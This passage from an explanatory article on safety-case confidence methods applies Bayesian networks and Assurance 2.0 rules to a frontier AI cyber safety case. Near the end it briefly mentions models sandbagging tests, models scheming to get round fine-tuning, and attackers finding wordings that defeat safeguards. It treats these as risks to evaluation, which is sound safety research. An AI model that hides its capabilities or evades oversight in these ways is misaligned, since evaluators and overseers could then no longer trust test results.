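As recently as May 2024, in a revision of their earlier report, Bloomfield and Rushby expected any reasonable estimate to lie between the results of the two older rules, the sum of doubts and the product. Here that range is 0.55 to 0.612, and every newer rule gives a higher result. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the two older rules for general use, because the resulting confidence falls steeply as an argument grows. For example, if each claim rests on three subclaims and a side-claim, and the assessor is 99% confident in everything at the bottom, the product rule gives 96% confidence one level up, 85% at the second level, about 52% at the third and under 8% at the fourth.

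That arithmetic is correct. An argument of this shape rests on 256 separate items, and if they are independent, the chance that all of them are true is under 8%. The newer rules for averages, containment and the product of doubts instead estimate how much of the doubt about the parent claim the subclaims remove, and the parent claim may be true even if one of its subclaims is false. Bloomfield and Rushby still recommend the older rules as a supplement, because they are highly sensitive to weak subclaims and so can show where to investigate.

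### How well the reply holds up

The check on logic prevents misleading confidence figures only if assessors reject weak subclaims, and Assurance 2.0 sets no threshold for rejecting them. An assessor would obviously reject a subclaim with 0.1% confidence, but might accept one with 60%. Suppose an assessor accepts 20 subclaims, 19 at 99% and one at 60%. Their equal-weight average is 97%, but their product is about 50%.

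Bloomfield and Rushby recommend comparing how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. The weight of the evidence must cross "some threshold", which they leave to judgement and numerical experiments. In their software testing network, with the inputs as printed, a correct system is about seven times as likely to pass as a faulty one, and an assessor would still have to decide whether seven is enough. Their reply therefore deals with the extreme counterexamples, but not always with moderate versions of the same problem.

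The weighted average can also overstate confidence. If a claim requires all its subclaims to hold, confidence in it cannot exceed confidence in the weakest subclaim. For the three subclaims in the table, that limit is 0.8, but the weighted average is 0.865. The average is valid if the subclaims instead cover situations that cannot occur together. Suppose a delivery robot's next trip has a 50% chance of being in dry daylight, a 30% chance of being in daytime rain and a 20% chance of being at night. If confidence that the robot would make the trip safely is 90%, 85% and 80% in these conditions, confidence that the next trip will be safe is 86.5%. Confidence that the robot can handle *all three* conditions is at most 80% and could be as low as 55%.

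Bloomfield and Rushby explain their rule in a similar way, by dividing the possible scenarios into separate groups. Many safety claims do not fit this reading. For example, "All identified hazards are under control" requires every subclaim to be true. Their own testing argument does not fit it either. They average 99% confidence in the specification, 92% in the oracle and 97% in the tests having passed to get 96%, but the argument needs all three to be true together. They acknowledge that this calculation ignores the dependencies, and use it to introduce the BBN.

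The product-of-doubts rule combines two diverse legs by multiplying their doubts. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, an assessor is 95% confident from testing that a program contains no unreachable code, and 90% confident from static analysis. Multiplying doubts of 5% and 10% gives 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5%. The assessor is also 90% confident in a side-claim that the legs are diverse and independent enough, and multiplying by this reduces the result to 89.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby comment that diversity adds little when confidence in the side-claim is low, but here the result is lower than for either leg alone. An assessor who followed the rule would therefore have more confidence in the claim by using only the testing.

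This happens because multiplying by the side-claim gives no credit to the case in which the legs are not independent. But even if static analysis adds nothing to the tests, the tests still give 95% confidence. Counting that case gives

0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 99.05%,

assuming that confidence in each leg by itself does not depend on the side-claim. Doubt is then about 1%, not 10.5%. The correction makes the rule coherent, but it still relies on a good estimate of independence, and Littlewood and Wright's network showed how much a shared error can upset such an estimate.

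Revising a method to handle every counterexample would not show that it is accurate, because counterexamples test only coherence, meaning whether the results respond sensibly to changes in the inputs. A method could pass every such test and still give 95% confidence to claims that turn out to be true only 70% of the time. Graydon and Holloway suggest going further by studying whether different people using a method on the same argument get similar results, whether different acceptable arguments for the same system give similar results, and whether systems with higher calculated confidence have fewer accidents. The last study would be the most informative and probably the hardest, because accidents are rare and most safety cases are confidential.

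Bloomfield and Rushby's numbers have a less demanding role than those produced by the methods in the NASA study. They want to use them to compare arguments, find weak spots and decide how much assurance effort a less critical system needs, while the decision to deploy rests mainly on logic and the search for defeaters. A method can be useful for those purposes without being accurate enough to justify a deployment by itself, but they have not yet tested whether theirs is useful.

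### What practitioners think

In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners who write and review these arguments. The practitioners had an average of 16 years' experience in system assurance and came from industries including cars, aviation, defence and nuclear power. All 19 relied on review by colleagues or independent experts, 12 had used defeaters and nine had used checklists.

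Quantitative methods were much less popular. Thirteen of the 19 viewed them negatively, three gave unclear answers and two had no opinion because they did not know of any. The only person in favour had used a Bayesian method and found that experts gave more useful judgements when they could react to an initial figure, even an arbitrary one.

Several of the practitioners' objections resemble Graydon and Holloway's. Practitioners doubted that the methods gave trustworthy results, and some thought a baseless number was worse than none because managers might believe it. One expected trouble explaining to a regulator where a figure such as 86% had come from. Others doubted that experts could turn their knowledge into reliable inputs, or objected to the work involved. Diemert and colleagues note that one BBN method needs two inputs for every node, and that an industrial safety case can have around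 500 nodes, so an assessor would have to choose and defend about 1,000 numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to use BBNs only at selected steps, which would reduce this work.

Sixteen of the 19 practitioners thought that some form of confidence assessment should be mandatory or at least recommended.

Diemert and colleagues recruited participants mainly through their own professional networks, so the 13 critics out of 19 participants cannot be taken as an estimate for the profession. The sample can show which objections experienced people raise, and that these are not confined to academic critics. It is much weaker evidence of how well the methods work, because only two participants had used a quantitative method on a real system. One was the Bayesian user, who liked it, and the other's opinion was unclear. None of the 13 critics reported such use, so their answers are better evidence of why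 practitioners avoid these methods than of what happens when someone tries one.

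## A trial on a frontier AI safety case, and the limits of the transfer

In February 2025, Stephen Barrett and colleagues tried out Assurance 2.0 on part of a safety case for a frontier AI model. The trial, described in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, did not use a BBN. It started from a template for a cyber inability argument that Arthur Goemans and colleagues had published in 2024. Tests can support the claim that a model cannot give attackers meaningful help with familiar kinds of cyberattack, but they cannot cover kinds that nobody has thought of. For those, the argument relies on the developer noticing the new attacks and taking the model offline in time.

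### The seven-day argument

Barrett and colleagues examined the claim that this would take at most seven days. It has three subclaims: monitoring detects any new kind of attack within one day, the developer revises the safety case within the next five days, and the developer takes the model offline within one day of the main safety claim becoming false. Each subclaim rests on evidence and a side-claim. For the shutdown, the evidence is a successful test of the emergency procedure, and the side-claim is that the test was realistic. With one more side-claim, that no time passes between the stages, there are seven components in total.

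| Part of the argument | Confidence from evidence | Confidence in side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Revision within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Shutdown within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| No delay between stages | none | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Barrett and colleagues chose these inputs only as illustrations. The seven doubts add up to 1.5, so the sum-of-doubts rule gives a confidence of −0.5, which they round up to 0. The product rule gives 0.17. To reach 95% with seven equally strong components, an assessor would need about 99.3% confidence in each one under either rule. A complete safety case would have many more components, so each would need even higher confidence.

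They suspected that the rules were part of the problem. Both rules ignore the possibility that all three stages depend on the same people and budget, and Barrett and colleagues name BBNs as one way to model such dependencies. But when Bloomfield and Rushby reanalysed the example in December 2025, they concluded that the product was exactly right. Each stage begins only after the previous one has succeeded, so the estimates are already conditional on that success, as their conditional-chain rule requires. (They report 21.8% because they leave out the side-claim about delays.) A BBN with the same conditional probabilities would give the same answer. Whatever the rule, an assessor with 48% confidence in detection cannot have more than 48% confidence that all three stages will meet their deadlines.

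The product is exact only for the claim that every stage meets its own deadline. The seven-day claim is slightly easier to satisfy, because a developer who took two days to detect an attack could still finish on time by revising the safety case in four. A network with the length of each stage as a variable could account for this. It would do little to address the most serious doubt, that attackers hide their work and some attacks go unnoticed for weeks.

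### A panel of AI forecasters

Barrett and colleagues got the inputs from 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, instead of a panel of human experts. They gave each copy a role such as economist or policy analyst. The copies followed a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. The process ran for up to five rounds and ended early if the answers were close enough. The final average gave more weight to the copies whose answers had changed least.

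Barrett and colleagues tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the website's human forecasters, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened. This is encouraging, but calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful, because someone who gave every question the same probability could be well calibrated without being able to tell a strong claim from a weak one.

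Barrett and colleagues expected panels like this to become more useful as models improved. In the meantime, they envisaged developers using human experts, alone or with help from AI.

Unlike questions on Metaculus, many questions in a safety case may never be resolved. Barrett and colleagues' panel gave a 69% probability to the objection that serious attacks may stay undisclosed, and it is hard to see how anyone could score that estimate. Across ten runs of the panel on eight such objections, the standard deviations were only 4 to 7 percentage points, so the estimates are reproducible. This is weak evidence that they are accurate, because the panel's 50 copies of one model share the same training and are likely to make the same mistakes.

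A later paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), compared how nine human cybersecurity experts and simulated experts run on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the same questions about cyber risk. The two groups gave similar probabilities that steps in an attack would succeed. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts often expected AI to make much less difference, and they were less uncertain. They therefore predicted a lower total risk, and the gap was larger for more advanced AI capabilities. There is no record of outcomes to show which group was more accurate.

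### Two tests with a shared weakness

A BBN would be more useful for the tests that support an inability argument. The network below and its numbers are invented. It has a node for whether the model has a dangerous capability, a node for whether capability elicitation (getting a model to show in testing the most it can do) is adequate, and a node for the result of each test. Arrows run from the first two nodes to every test result. A model "passes" a test if the evaluators do not find the capability.

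Before testing, the assessor is 80% confident that the model lacks the capability and, independently, 90% confident that elicitation is adequate. A model without the capability always passes. A model with the capability passes each test with probability 0.1 if elicitation is adequate, and always passes if it is not. After n passes, the probability that the model has the capability is

0.2 × (0.9 × 0.1^n + 0.1) / [0.8 + 0.2 × (0.9 × 0.1^n + 0.1)].

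| Tests passed | Doubt, with shared elicitation | Doubt, if the tests are wrongly treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Any larger number | never below 2.4% | approaches 0 |

A capable model has a 19% chance of passing the first test. If it passes, there is a 53% chance that elicitation was inadequate, which raises its chance of passing the second test to 57%. An assessor who treats the tests as independent would put that chance at 19%. The limit of 2.4% comes from capable models that no test of this kind would detect.

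The network also lets evaluators compare ways to reduce doubt. One way is to check their elicitation by trying to find a known capability that the developer has hidden in a copy of the model. Suppose they would find it 95% of the time if their elicitation were adequate and 20% of the time if it were not. If the real model has already passed two ordinary tests, finding the hidden capability would reduce doubt from 2.7% to 0.8%, while passing a third ordinary test would reduce it only to 2.5%.

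Inadequate elicitation is a realistic concern. Researchers have shown that AI models can deliberately underperform on tests, known as sandbagging, and a sandbagging model might hide the same capability in every test. Some of the eight objections that Barrett and colleagues put to their AI panel also concern elicitation. The panel gave a 73% probability to the objection that attackers' own datasets undermine the evaluation, and 19% to the objection that models scheme and so get round fine-tuning, the extra training evaluators can use to bring out a model's abilities.

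### When inability no longer holds

Developers of the leading models can no longer argue that their models are too weak to help with cyberattacks. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because it was much better at hacking than earlier models, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Attackers had already made serious use of earlier models. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a state-sponsored espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical operations. Anthropic had reported the campaign in November 2025.

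Barrett and colleagues had expected that developers would need stronger arguments as models improved, such as that safeguards will stop misuse or that the model can be trusted not to cause harm. A BBN can represent these arguments too, but several features of frontier AI make its inputs harder to justify than those for a nuclear protection system.

The calculations for failure-free testing assume that tests resemble real use. Attackers search for inputs that make an AI model's safeguards fail, whereas the inputs to a reactor's protection software are not chosen to defeat it. A safeguard might fail on 1 in 100,000 ordinary requests and still fail every time for an attacker who has found the right wording. If that attacker publishes the wording, thousands of people can use it. A single probability of failure on demand therefore means little unless the safety case also specifies who is making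 the demands and how hard they are trying to defeat the safeguard.

Failures can also go unnoticed. When an aircraft crashes, people know about it, but someone who uses a model to break into a company has reason to keep quiet. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that criminals are seriously misusing a model, and that such misuse would have a 50% chance of coming to light within a year. A year without reports would lower the assessor's estimate from 20% to 11%. If such misuse always came to light within a year, the estimate would fall to zero.

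Developers also replace models often, which limits how much evidence they can accumulate. Rushby and colleagues' approach to aircraft used six months of safe operation to support confidence in the next six, but a new AI model is a different system, possibly with very different abilities. Murray and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the hacking tasks in the Cybench benchmark in May 2024, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved more than half of them the following year. Confidence in elicitation may not carry over either, because a method that brings out one model's abilities may not work as well on another. A BBN could link the old model's record to the new one, but someone would have to estimate how similar the two models are.

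Unknown harms are probably the hardest problem. Assurance 2.0 requires assessors to show that any remaining doubt poses little risk. Barrett and colleagues point out that assessors can hardly do this for a new kind of attack, because nobody knows how it would work or what damage it would do. An argument can also easily leave harms out. In their own example, the case that seven days is fast enough relies on the premise that no past attack of a new kind caused more than $1 billion in losses in the seven days after its detection. That premise omits damage done before detection, as well as deaths and other non-financial harms. A BBN has the same weakness, because it can calculate only with the possibilities its designer included. The designer could add a node for "something else", but would have little evidence for its probability.

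### The risk if the argument is wrong

Bloomfield and Rushby give a simple formula for including doubt about a safety argument in an estimate of total risk:

R = P(ok) × R(ok) + (1 − P(ok)) × R(not ok).

P(ok) is confidence that the argument is correct, R(ok) is the risk if it is correct, and R(not ok) is the risk without the argument's support. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in a million if the argument is correct and 1 in 100 without its support, and the assessor is 95% confident in the argument. The total risk is then 0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 1 in 2,000. That is 500 times the risk stated in the argument, and almost all of it comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong.

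| Change to the example | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | about 1 in 2,000 |
| R(ok) falls to zero | 1 in 2,000 |
| P(ok) rises to 99.9% | about 1 in 91,000 |
| R(not ok) falls to 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 170,000 |

Lowering the argument's own risk figure further achieves almost nothing. The change in the last row might come from a backup safeguard that would still work if the main argument were wrong, as long as the same mistake did not undermine both.

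The formula also shows that a catastrophic-risk threshold can require very high confidence in the argument. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues uses a threshold of 1 in 10 million per year. If R(not ok) is 1 in 100, staying below that threshold requires more than 99.999% confidence, even if a correct argument would mean no risk. In the elicitation example, repeated testing cannot raise confidence above 97.6%. A lower R(not ok) would reduce the confidence required, but for frontier AI, R(not ok) is probably the hardest of the three inputs to estimate because it includes harms that nobody has foreseen.

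### Current practice and the case for numbers

No frontier developer or government institute appears to have published a BBN, or an overall numerical confidence, for a frontier AI safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) report that the vast majority of analyses in AI alignment researchers' safety cases are qualitative. They also expect many quantitative methods from traditional safety engineering to work poorly for frontier AI. Habli himself co-wrote one of the BBN methods in the NASA study. The paper's example safety case uses a notation in which an author can mark a claim as having a separate statement of confidence, but it gives no numbers.

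Their main criticism is that existing AI safety cases depend too much on testing a finished model. In aerospace, they argue, confidence comes from careful decisions throughout development, and tests are only one part of the argument. The invented network supports their point. For example, evidence that the developer had kept hacking material out of the training data might raise the assessor's initial confidence that the model lacks the capability from 80% to 95%. Doubt after two passes would then be 0.6% instead of 2.7%, because this evidence does not depend on elicitation.

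Researchers have also begun to use Bayesian networks to estimate how much harm AI misuse might cause. Murray and colleagues built nine models of different kinds of cyberattack. Each model combines the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage from a successful attack, and links these to an AI system's benchmark scores. In seven of the nine, the best AI available at the time increased the expected damage. The researchers advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

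Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, propose similar networks for deciding when cyber risk from AI becomes intolerable, using phishing as their example. They describe Bayesian networks as underexplored in AI risk management, and warn that data are scarce, validation is difficult, and the networks need constant updating. Such networks could help estimate R(ok) or R(not ok) in the total-risk formula, but they do not estimate P(ok), the confidence that a safety argument is correct.

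There are still good reasons to put numbers on that confidence. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to get credible figures but thought that the work of producing them could improve a safety case. Numbers can also help people decide which doubts to work on first. In the seven-day example, resolving the doubt about undetected attacks would raise overall confidence from 0.17 to 0.25, while resolving the doubt about whether executives would shut the model down would raise it only to 0.20.

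Their formula for deciding which doubt to investigate first makes poor use of this information. It adds the effect on confidence to the probability that the doubt is justified, then divides by the effort required. The resulting scores are 1.38 for detection and 0.85 for shutdown. Without the effect on confidence, they would be 1.25 and 0.81, so the calculation of confidence has little effect on them. Barrett and colleagues do recommend checking how sensitive the scores are to the weights.

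Using numbers can also help reviewers notice when they disagree. Two reviewers might both call a developer's elicitation "good" when one means it is 90% likely to be adequate and the other means 99%. In the invented network, after the model passes two tests, the first reviewer should have 2.7% doubt that the model is safe on this point and the second should have 0.5%. If they wrote down their estimates, they would know to examine the elicitation before running a third test.
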